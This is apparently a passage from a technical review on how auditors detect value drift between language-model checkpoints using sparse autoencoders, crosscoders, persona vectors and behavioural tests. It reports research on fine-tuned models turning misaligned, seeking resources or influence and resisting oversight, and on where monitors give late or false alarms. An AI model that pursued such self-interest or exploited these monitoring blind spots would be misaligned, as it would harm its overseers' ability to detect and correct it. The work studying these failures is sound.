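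Training several SAEs and trusting only the features that recur can help, but it can also miss useful features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most frequently recurring ones to initialise a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. But some of its features had moved towards less stable directions during that training, so at least some of those directions are useful.

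### Predicting stability from one run

Training many sparse autoencoders (SAEs) takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single SAE which features would recur in others. They trained three SAEs on the tiny model Pythia-70m and called a feature stable if it appeared in all three and unstable if it appeared in only one. They then measured six properties of each feature, such as how often it is active and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. A simple classifier using these properties ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using only how often each is active.

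The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It ranked 82% of pairs correctly. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the dictionary's directions should be less constrained in a crowded region.

The classifier worked well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it ranked 77% of pairs correctly when the researchers rescaled the six measurements for that model, but only 41% when they didn't, which is worse than guessing. It leaves out features that recurred in only one of the other two SAEs, which are probably the hardest to predict. An auditor could use it to decide which features to check first, but would need to test it on crosscoders before relying on it.

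Settings matter a great deal as well. With 64 active features per token, 64% of the features in Lim and colleagues' SAEs were stable, and with 256 the figure was about 3%. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, made dictionaries more consistent by adding a small penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights. Among features that were still in use after training, the share that recurred across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, in the version they examined most closely, the number of features in use fell from 16,384 to 1,699. By my arithmetic that is

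 roughly 600 recurring features instead of at most 330, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from ending up with a dictionary of a more suitable size. A smaller dictionary also has less room for rare concepts, so the auditor may be exchanging false alarms for missed changes.

### More discoveries, more false alarms

The crosscoder's design involves the same tradeoff. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured it with artificial models, for which they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 random directions to stand for concepts, with 51 exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Each artificial activation was the sum of a few concepts plus a little noise, and they applied a random transformation to the second model's concepts to imitate a different architecture. They counted a concept as found if a crosscoder feature had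 a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder's advantage in finding the exclusive concepts was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably the case with real models. However, it usually also had a higher rate of false positives. Some were reserved features that matched no concept, which an auditor might be able to discard because they are hard to interpret. Others matched a concept that both models had. These are more dangerous because they can have a clear meaning and still lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that only one model has the concept.

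Some false positives are unavoidable when a crosscoder reserves a number of features for each model that is fixed in advance. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, it reserved 6,554 for each. With the same settings, it would reserve the same number for each of two identical models, so the number of reserved features can't measure how much a model has changed.

Standard crosscoders are biased in the other direction, towards shared features. Switching to BatchTopK does not remove this bias, because it keeps the features with the greatest combined strength in the two models. When Minder and colleagues selected the strongest features separately for each model, the crosscoder produced more chat-only features, but decoupling increased and the number that passed Latent Scaling did not rise. The bias towards shared features seems to suppress false differences along with real ones.

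On real models, the dedicated design looked better. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared its reserved features with the 500 features per model that a standard crosscoder rated as most exclusive. Many more of the standard crosscoder's features had an equivalent in the other model, according to the model-stitching test. But they had first removed features that were inactive, hard to interpret or had no clear effect under steering, which would have removed many of the dedicated design's false positives too. The result therefore applies to the features left after careful screening. That screening takes work, including about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each pair of models to write and check feature descriptions.

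Published false-positive rates don't always measure false positives in the usual sense. Kassem and colleagues report a rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for the version with designated shared features, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds no relevant feature for a model, which most people would call a miss. Of the top three features for each model, usually only the highest-ranked one had a systematic effect under steering, so many of the other candidates were false alarms by the usual definition.

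### Null tests with nothing to find

The most direct way to count false alarms is a null comparison, which compares a model with an identical copy of itself. Kassem and colleagues did this with Delta-Crosscoder, using two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because the method deliberately amplifies small differences. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means the two decoder vectors are equally long, and none of the features passed further checks.

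It was also an easy test to pass. Identical models produce identical activations, so the difference that Delta-Crosscoder tries to explain is exactly zero for every token, and its extra loss term rewards equal directions. The result shows that the method doesn't invent differences between identical models, but it leaves open what happens when two models differ everywhere in small, meaningless ways, as an auditor should expect after any retraining.

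A better test would compare two models that differ only in their random seed. A search of arXiv in December 2026 found no crosscoder study that does this, though one may exist elsewhere. The possible null tests answer different questions:

| Pair of models | What differs | What an exclusive feature would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the March checkpoint | Nothing | The crosscoder created it |
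| Two runs continued from March on the same data | Chance in the latest training | The crosscoder created it, or chance changed the model |
| Two runs from scratch on the same data | Chance throughout training | The same, with more room for chance |

The last two rows mix false differences with real ones. Separately trained models refuse different prompts, so some of the exclusive features a crosscoder finds in such a pair could be real. The auditor's only mistake would be attributing them to the April news. Latent Scaling and steering could help show which features are real, and the null comparison would show how many real ones to expect when neither the data nor the recipe has changed.

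Suppose a crosscoder comparing the March and April checkpoints finds 130 exclusive features that pass both checks. A second crosscoder compares two runs that were both continued from March on the same data. If it finds about 120, the auditor has little reason to look for a cause beyond chance. If it finds 10, most of the 130 need another explanation. The comparison is fair only if both crosscoders have the same size and settings and are trained on the same kind of text, and the auditor should train each one with several seeds.

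Repeating the crosscoder training takes far less computing than the extra model runs would at the scale of a commercial assistant. Jiralerspong and Bricken collected the activations in about a day on three processors, then trained each crosscoder in about a day on one. A first test could avoid the extra model runs by using the existing PolyPythias models, but these are small, and the number of false alarms in a much larger model could be quite different.

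## How can features be followed through a long series of checkpoints?

A company that retrains its assistant every month will have a dozen checkpoints after a year, and an auditor may want to follow the distrust feature through all of them. Training a separate crosscoder for each neighbouring pair would produce eleven unconnected lists of features. To get one continuous record, researchers either apply one frozen dictionary to every checkpoint, train a dictionary for each checkpoint and match their features, or train one dictionary on all checkpoints together. Each approach can produce apparent changes that did not happen in the model.

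### One frozen dictionary

The auditor trains a sparse autoencoder once, stops adjusting it, and runs every checkpoint's activations through it. Each feature then stands for the same direction every month. If $\bar a_f(t)$ is the average activation of feature $f$ on the probe set at checkpoint $t$, its drift by the last checkpoint $T$ is

$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) trains a dictionary only on the original model and applies it unchanged to every later checkpoint.

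The dictionary has to fit the first checkpoint before it can be a reference for the rest. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) used frozen dictionaries to limit how far features drift while a model learns a series of tasks. For one Llama model, the public dictionaries reconstructed only about 57% of the variance in the activations, so they trained their own, which reconstructed about 90%.

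A dictionary that fits the model at first can become stale, meaning that it no longer fits. Suppose the distrust feature keeps a strength of 2, but training turns its direction by 60 degrees. Its strength measured along the old direction is $2\cos 60^\circ = 1$, so distrust seems to have halved. A concept that is new to the model has no entry in the dictionary, so it either ends up in the reconstruction error or raises the activation of old features that point in a similar direction.

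Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a frozen dictionary to study training that rewards a model for correct answers to mathematics problems. They compared 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saved every 50 steps. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active at both the first checkpoint and a later one by the number active at either. The overlap fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. If the same number of features were active at the first and last checkpoints, about 83% of those active at the start were still active at the end.

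The changes were largest near the model's output. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer the researchers examined. The features that grew mostly concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. When the researchers added these features' directions to the original model's activations, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format rose less, from 27.5% to 33.3%. Most of the change the dictionary detected was therefore in how the model presented its answers.

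Du and colleagues give two reasons to think that their dictionary still fit the model at later checkpoints. The share of variance it failed to reconstruct rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, and the number of active features stayed at 32. The second reason is not evidence, because their type of dictionary always keeps exactly 32 features active. The first is evidence, but they had trained the dictionary on activations pooled from all 13 checkpoints, so it had already been fitted to the later ones. It also missed more than half of the variance from the beginning, which is worse than the public dictionaries that Ning and colleagues replaced. The model could have changed in that unreconstructed part without any feature drifting.

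Pooling has a practical cost too. An auditor who wanted the same protection for next month's checkpoint would have to train the dictionary again.

### When refitting helps

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a dictionary trained only on the original model. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each time on text produced by the previous generation. A matched control started from the same model and received the same amount of training per generation, but on human-collected text. They then compared how well the original dictionary worked on the two lines of models.

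The dictionary worked progressively worse on the models trained on their own output. In Gemma, the early layer barely changed, while the late layer had a large and growing reconstruction gap. Continuing to train the dictionary on each new generation removed most of the gap in both models.

They explain this with a simplified dictionary that keeps only the few directions in which activations vary most. Let $\Sigma_t$ describe how the activations vary at generation $t$, let $P_0$ be the projection onto the directions the dictionary originally kept, and let $P_t$ be the projection onto the best directions now. The cost of keeping the old dictionary is

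$$S(t) = \mathrm{tr}\big[(P_t-P_0)\Sigma_t\big]$$

The staleness cost is the variance that the best current directions capture, minus the variance that the old ones capture. Suppose there are two directions with variances of 10 and 1, and the dictionary keeps only the first, leaving an error of 1. If the high-variance direction turns by 30 degrees, the old dictionary's error rises to 3.25. Refitting brings it back to 1, so the staleness cost is 2.25. If both variances double and nothing turns, the error rises to 2, but refitting can't reduce it. A rise in reconstruction error therefore indicates staleness only to the extent that refitting removes it.

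Refitting can still make the record of an individual feature misleading, because the new dictionary may divide the same subspace into different features. If the old dictionary had one feature for distrust and the new one has two perpendicular features, each at 45 degrees to that direction, each new feature captures only about 71% of the distrust signal's strength. An auditor who followed either one would report a fall in distrust even if the model had not changed.

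Gupte and colleagues looked for this by training probes to recognise things such as a text's topic or a person's profession. In Pythia, probes that used only the best one, two or five features still did worse than in the control after refitting, but probes that used all the features did about as well as in the control, so the information was still there but spread over more features. Gemma's results were mixed and showed no lasting loss of this kind, so refitting does not always have this problem.

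These models were badly damaged. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 2.13 times the control's, so an ordinary monthly update would probably move the subspace less. The researchers also trained each line of models only once, so they could not measure how much of the gap was due to chance in training.

Both studies found the most change in late layers, which is a reason to be careful with Du and colleagues' result. Some of the late-layer drift could come from the frozen dictionary fitting those layers poorly, although error rose only slightly at layer 27, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation. An auditor can check by refitting a copy of the dictionary at each checkpoint and comparing its error with the frozen dictionary's, while still measuring drift with the frozen one.

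A frozen dictionary still won't work if the company retrains the model from scratch each month. The auditor would then need to align the models first or use one of the other methods.

### Matching separate dictionaries

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a new dictionary for each of seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, at four layers per model. They identified a feature by the text that activates it. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they ran the same 20,000 tokens through both and calculated the correlation $r$ between every old feature and every new one.

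They then pair the features with the Hungarian method, which chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. A small invented example shows why the choice of method matters:

| | New feature X | New feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Old feature A** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Old feature B** | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Pairing the most similar features first would join A to X and leave B with Y, for a total similarity of 1.0. The Hungarian method joins A to Y and B to X, which raises the total to 1.5.

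Stecher and colleagues accept a pair only if its correlation is at least 0.5. A feature with an accepted match is stable, an old feature without one has died, and a new feature without one has been born. In the example, the Hungarian pairing gives two stable features, while pairing the most similar features first gives one stable feature, one death and one birth from the same correlations.

The threshold can also make gradual change look sudden. If a feature's correlation with its successor is 0.51 one month and 0.49 the next, the auditor records a death only in the second month, though the feature changed by almost the same amount in both. The threshold can also hide a large change that builds up over several checkpoints. Two successive matches of 0.8 can leave the first and last features with a correlation of only 0.28. The auditor would record one stable feature with all three checkpoints,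 but a death and a birth if the middle one were missing.

Some births and deaths will be caused by the dictionaries rather than the model, since two dictionaries trained on identical activations can learn different features. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis from other random starting points and found that the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12%. This suggests the totals are fairly reliable, but the features themselves could still differ between runs. Their method also counts a feature as alive only if it is active on at least 0.5% of the tokens. A feature for distrust of election officials would probably never be active that often in general text, so the auditor would need a lower threshold or a more specialised set of texts.

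The histories seem to contain useful information. In Pythia-410M, removing the 49 longest-lived features together raised the model's prediction error by 0.52. Removing a similar number of features that resembled them at the end of training but had been less stable raised it by 0.14. Removing the long-lived features also did more damage in Pythia-160M, but the difference was less certain. Nearly all the damage in that smaller model came from features for things like broken characters, and removing only the 32 long-lived features with a reasonably clear meaning had almost no effect. A long history is therefore a poor guide to which interpretable features matter.

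### One dictionary for the whole series

A crosscoder can learn one list of features for more than two checkpoints, so the features don't need to be matched afterward. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to a series of pretraining checkpoints in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They found that most features began to form around a specific point in training, and that more complex ones appeared later. They connect this to an earlier account of training, in which a model first learns the statistics of text and then learns features.

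Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each. They took the checkpoints for each crosscoder from a single training run, so that differences in tokenizer, data mixture or objective could not explain what they found. To see which features mattered for grammar, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb form would fall if a feature were set to zero. If $E_c$ is that effect at checkpoint $c$, the checkpoint's share is

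$$\frac{|E_c|}{\sum_{c'}|E_{c'}|}$$

In Pythia-1B, a feature for the word ending "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same points. More general grammatical detectors tended to replace detectors for particular word fragments. This continued long after accuracy on the grammar test had levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, so the features behind a test score can keep changing while the score stays steady.

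These shares depend on which checkpoints the auditor includes. If a feature has an effect of 1 in March and 1 in April, each month has a share of one half. Adding a May checkpoint with an effect of 2 cuts both shares to a quarter, even though nothing about March or April has changed. Retraining the crosscoder to include May could also change its list of features, and so change its account of earlier months. The auditor should keep the old crosscoder and check whether its account of those months agrees with the new one.

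A joint dictionary can also date a feature too late. Bayazit and colleagues give the standard crosscoder loss, whose penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. A feature that was weak in March and strong in May might seem to first appear in May. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for large contributions. They also use a gate that lets a feature be active at some checkpoints and inactive at others on the same input. But the gate has a threshold, so a feature that grows steadily can still seem to switch on suddenly.

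The computation required limits how many checkpoints one crosscoder can cover. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that a crosscoder takes about 6 hours on one processor for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three, and they expect difficulties with many checkpoints of models above 7 billion parameters. Crosscoders also had more unused features when the checkpoints were far apart in training.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted one dictionary to the weights of 32 checkpoints instead of their activations. The weights came from the readout, the final table that turns a model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Across four models, their dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variation in these weights. Because this method needs no text, a changed probe set can't affect the result. But it covers only the readout, so it would miss a change that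 happened entirely in earlier layers.

### Dating a change

With only the March and April checkpoints, the auditor can't tell whether distrust rose steadily or all at once. Suppose the company also saved three checkpoints in between, and the five readings of $s$ are 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.8 and 1.9. Most of the rise happened between the third and fourth checkpoints. The auditor can check the training log for what the company did in that interval, such as adding a batch of news or changing a filter.

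Stecher and colleagues found a jump of this kind. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000 of Pythia-160M's training, the number of active features at layer 11 fell from 612 to 39. The model's overall prediction error kept improving, so the drop was not visible in an ordinary training curve. Giving the dictionary ten times as much training at the final checkpoint produced 38 active features instead of 37, so the dictionary did not cause the drop. The layer's largest activation, which is measured without a dictionary, also fell from 108 to 15 in the same interval. The corresponding layer of the larger Pythia model showed no such collapse.

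Pythia's developers fixed the data and training settings before the run began, so the jump didn't come from a new data source or a change in settings. If a company had switched to a new filter at step 100,000, the filter would have looked like the obvious cause.

Coincidences are also fairly likely when the log lists many changes. If a company changed its filters in three of the last twelve months, and the filters have no effect on distrust, the largest jump has a one-in-four chance of falling in one of those months. He and colleagues used a more formal check to find when the readout changed most. They combined six measures of change, then repeatedly shifted each measure along the timeline by a different amount to see how well the peaks would line up by chance. In the Pythia models, the real peaks coincided between about steps 500 and 1,600 of 143,000. This is good evidence that several things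 changed together, but it doesn't show what made them change.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a change. Du and colleagues report that about 86% of the growth in the amplified features happened before step 50, their first checkpoint after the original model, so their series can't show whether that growth was sudden or gradual.

Dates based on a model's answers can also be too late. He et al. gave Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000 of its training. The model gave "is" a higher probability than "are", but applying the finished model's readout to the same internal state reversed the order. The internal state already contained the information, but the earlier readout did not yet express it. In small models trained on the same data, raising only the readout's learning rate closed this gap sooner. A change in the training recipe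 can therefore change when a behaviour appears, even if the data are the same. If the assistant's distrust first appears in its April answers, the relevant log entry could be from March.

To test an entry in the log, the company can go back to the last checkpoint before the jump and continue training without the suspected change. Du and colleagues did something similar when their model seemed to stop improving. They suspected the learning rate, which their schedule had been lowering, so they restarted from the plateau with a constant rate. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. A control run of the same length with the old, falling rate would have made the case stronger.

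## How can a change of values be told from other changes?

Suppose the auditor has dated the jump in distrust and shown that it is larger than chance would produce. The auditor still can't tell from the answers alone whether the April assistant differs from the March one in what it believes, how it turns beliefs into answers, or what it pursues.

### One behaviour fits many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a strong version of this for human behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores each action by how much the person wants it, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner covers everything between wanting and acting, including biases and mistakes, and false beliefs belong there too. If $\pi$ is the behaviour, then

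$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$. Any reward function is consistent with $\pi$, because one can always pair it with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such a planner, however absurd it seems. Someone who pursues $R$ competently behaves exactly like someone who pursues $-R$ and gets every decision backwards, and the second description is only a couple of minus signs longer. Other absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. To infer what the person wants, the observer has to assume something about the planner that the behaviour can't confirm.

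The auditor's job is slightly easier, because the auditor only has to determine whether something changed. If the March and April assistants had the same planner, any difference in behaviour would have to come from different goals, even if the auditor couldn't identify those goals. But retraining usually changes the planner by adding facts and altering habits, so the auditor needs another way to hold beliefs fixed.

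### Stating the same facts to both checkpoints

Suppose the March checkpoint recommends a certain painkiller and the April checkpoint doesn't. April may have read about a recall, or it may have become more cautious. As a rough model, say that the assistant recommends the medicine when

$$B > w\,q\,H$$

where $B$ is the benefit, $q$ is the probability it assigns to a serious side effect, $H$ is how bad the side effect would be, and $w$ is how heavily it weighs harm against benefit. A recall changes $q$, which is a belief. Greater caution changes $w$, which is closer to a value. With invented numbers, $B = 10$ and $H = 100$:

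| Checkpoint | $q$ | $w$ | Weighted harm | Recommends it? | Recommends it when told the risk is 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.05 | 1 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| April, if it learned of a recall | 0.20 | 1 | 20 | No | Yes |
| April, if it became more cautious | 0.05 | 4 | 20 | No | No |

The two April models behave identically until the auditor states the facts. The auditor might explain in the prompt that the recall concerned one faulty batch, that the regulator has since cleared the medicine, and that 5% of patients have the side effect. The prompt should also describe the benefit and the alternatives, because April's training data may have described a better painkiller, which would lower $B$.

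Testing only one stated risk can miss a small change in values. If $w$ had risen only to 1.5, the weighted harm at a 5% risk would be 7.5, and the April model would still recommend the medicine. The auditor can instead repeat the question with stated risks from 1% to 20% and find where each checkpoint stops recommending the medicine. This threshold is $q = B/(wH)$, which is 10% for the March model and for the April model that read about the recall, 6.7% for the slightly more cautious model, and 2.5% for the very cautious one.

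All this depends on both checkpoints accepting the information in the prompt. Suppose the April model that learned of the recall estimates the risk at 20% and gives its own estimate and the stated risk equal weight. If the prompt states a risk of 5%, the model acts on 12.5%. The weighted harm is then 12.5, and the model declines, as a cautious model would. Asking how many of 1,000 patients will have the side effect is a partial check, but a model can repeat a figure without relying on it. Using an invented medicine is a better check, because neither checkpoint has read anything about it.

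The auditor should also ask about other risks, such as a mountain route or a loan. If April has become stricter only about medicines, it may just have picked up a habit of sending people to a doctor.

### When a model doubts what it is told

Training can make a model refuse to accept stated facts. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes "date confusion" in Gemini models. The researchers gave Gemini 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often it doubted, in its reasoning or answer, that the year was 2026. If an auditor tested such a model's caution by telling it about a recall in 2026, its response might reflect doubt about the date more than caution.

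To find the source, the researchers fine-tuned a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining on 10,000 prompts from the open model Olmo 3, varying only the answers. The doubts persisted when a newer Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the researchers used the Olmo developers' own set, which came from two other companies' models. Most of the effect came from 734 prompts for which one of the answers mentioned a date. Swapping the answers to those prompts switched the behaviour on or off, but deleting the prompts barely changed it.

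A company that changes which model writes its training answers could therefore change how readily its assistant believes a prompt. The stated-facts test would then indicate a change in values even though only the planner had changed. The auditor should test separately in each checkpoint whether the assistant accepts the stated facts.

### Measuring a trait inside the model

An internal measure doesn't depend on the model's final answer. The usual approach starts from a description of a trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models from human judgements, a plain-language description is enough to build a persona vector, which is the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting groups of examples.

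*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* gives a full procedure for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it. They combined each with 30 questions and recorded the activations at the last token before the answer, giving 150 examples on each side. The direction is

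$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\rVert}$$

where $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ are the two averages. They built the directions once, from the model before fine-tuning. At each later checkpoint they ran 115 prompts that don't mention the traits and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction.

They then trained a predictor to estimate, from the seven movements, a checkpoint's rate of emergent misalignment, which is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to other subjects. On fine-tuning data it had not seen, the predictor missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints with misalignment rates above 6% and raised 5 false alarms on the other 251. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 and raised 64 false alarms. One trait score therefore seems a poor basis for calling a checkpoint misaligned, even when the trait's name fits the behaviour.

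The researchers fine-tuned four models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, as a matched control, fine-tuned another copy of each on safe answers to the same questions. Training on the safe answers produced almost no misalignment, but it moved the activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous advice did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. The pattern of movement across all seven traits separated the two groups much better than the size of the movement did.

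The monitor also gave little early warning. Of 24 runs that became misaligned, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four.

### Why a direction can change its meaning

A direction built in March measures whatever distinguished the two sets of prompts in March. Suppose April's training made the assistant's tone blunter, moving its activations 3 units along a "bluntness" direction. If that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with March's power-seeking direction, the power-seeking score rises by $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$, even though the model has not become more power-seeking.

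Building a new direction from April avoids using an outdated one, but the new direction depends on how April responds to a prompt such as "You have no safety constraints". A change in values could alter that response, and so alter the direction used to measure the change. It seems best to report scores with both directions, how similar the directions are, and whether the March direction still steers April's behaviour.

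The predictor goes out of date too. One form of it, calibrated on smaller models, missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. After recalibration on that model's own data, it missed 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, and recalibrating did not fix this reliably. The March assistant is therefore a bad baseline if it has already drifted.

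### Features for a character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, identified traits from the model's activations instead of choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour, steered the model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

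The strongest of these features responded to toxic speech from morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The increase in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

How far a change spreads beyond the training topic can help tell a change of values from a change of beliefs. A model trained on false advice about car maintenance might only have come to believe false things about cars, but that would not explain why it suggests robbing a bank when someone needs money. Wang and colleagues think that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it, who also behave badly in other ways.

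The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared somewhere between 25% and 75% bad examples. But the setting was favourable, because the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for, the fine-tuning was brief, and they expected the misaligned features to be among the largest changes. They note that studying longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

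*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison in four open models. For each model, it compared a version trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with a version trained on good advice in the same field, so that features that rise only because of the subject should cancel out. Even then, most of the 200 features that rose most had no evident connection with alignment. The researchers picked about 30 promising candidates per model by reading feature descriptions, and only 20% of these caused misalignment when used to steer the model. How much a feature had risen did not predict how strong its steering effect was.

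The features that worked could have large effects. Steering with one raised the misalignment rate of Gemma 3 27B to 62%, whereas fine-tuning on harmful advice had reached at most 35%. In three of the models, steering with random features from the same top 200 almost never produced coherent misalignment, so selecting features carefully was worthwhile. However, the comparison used one random seed throughout, so it doesn't show how much the list of features would change between training runs.

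Features whose activation falls also matter. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that can restore good behaviour when amplified but have little power to cause bad behaviour, and interprets them as protective. An auditor who looks only at features whose activation rose in April would miss the loss of a protective one.

Vetter and colleagues also tested whether ordinary text can cause this kind of change. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model generated from the same content did. A month of grim news may therefore affect a model's values less than a company's decision to rewrite the news as synthetic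 conversations, which is a change to the training pipeline.

### Known doses and a matched control

Kaplan compared behavioural and internal measures on models whose training contained a known amount of harmful material. The two models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. Every fine-tuned version was trained on 6,000 medical questions with the same settings, and only the share of subtly harmful answers differed, from none to all.

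The version with no harmful answers is the matched control, so any difference from it should come from the harmful content or from chance. Even training on correct advice lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points relative to the unmodified model, and lowered Qwen's by 31 points with its reasoning off. An auditor who compared the harmful versions only with the unmodified model would have blamed the harmful advice for those drops.

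The main test of disposition used 30 questions, each worded six ways, to measure whether the model would decline chances to expand its own resources, access or influence beyond what a task needed. Another 30 questions covered acceptance of oversight, and 35 covered harmful requests. A different model classified the answers. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers relative to the matched control.

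Kaplan first ran the null test on 40 configurations. Each model answered every question twice, and its two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability and very little from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would.

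The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that a test would detect 80% of the time, using the usual 5% significance level:

$$\text{minimum detectable drift} \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\times \mathrm{SE} = 2.8\,\mathrm{SE}$$

For Qwen with reasoning on, this was about 3 points. With reasoning off, it was 8 points in a typical comparison because the answers varied more. Halving it would take four times as many questions.

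| Harmful share of training answers | Drift in Qwen with reasoning on (points) | Drift in Qwen with reasoning off (points) | Drift in Llama (points) | Qwen's internal power-seeking score (% of full shift) | Llama's internal power-seeking score (% of full shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 20 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 49 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71 | 94 |
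| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94 | – |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100 | 100 |

The drift columns are for the self-interest questions.

At 75%, Qwen looked unchanged with its reasoning on, with a shift of 1.2 points that was well within the noise. The 90% interval ruled out a change of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30.4 points fewer aligned answers. Kaplan measured the internal scores using the code from the trait-space monitor. They rose with the dose in both models, and in Qwen they followed the behaviour seen with reasoning off.

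In a separate run at 75%, letting the model reason for up to 256 tokens hid most of the change, reducing the drift from about 21 points to 5. The model does not seem to have been concealing misaligned intentions, since fewer than 2% of its replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning, or that reasoning restores the effect of its earlier safety training.

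The internal scores rose smoothly, but a rise did not reliably indicate a change of values. Training on correct advice alone moved Qwen's power-seeking score about twice as far as the later addition of harmful content did, yet the model trained on correct advice was no more self-interested. Kaplan calls the scores "sensitive but not specific". On some traits, two runs with different seeds also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift, while changing the test prompts moved the scores by only 1% to 3%. An auditor with only the March and April checkpoints could easily mistake a large movement in the "power-seeking" score for value drift when fine-tuning itself had caused it.

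### What Kaplan's experiment supports

This is the best evidence so far that an auditor can separate a harmful change in disposition from the ordinary effects of training. The self-interest result is also hard to explain as new knowledge, because medical advice contains no facts about whether an AI system should acquire resources. A single overall score would have hidden this change. In a preliminary run over seven dimensions, the self-interest score fell by about 18 points, while the total moved by 2.6, which was within the noise.

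But the models are small, and Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, using far more harmful material than a monthly update is likely to contain. Kaplan did only one training run at most doses, so the jump at 90% with reasoning on could occur at a different dose in another run. The questions were also recognisable as tests, which is a concern with released models too.

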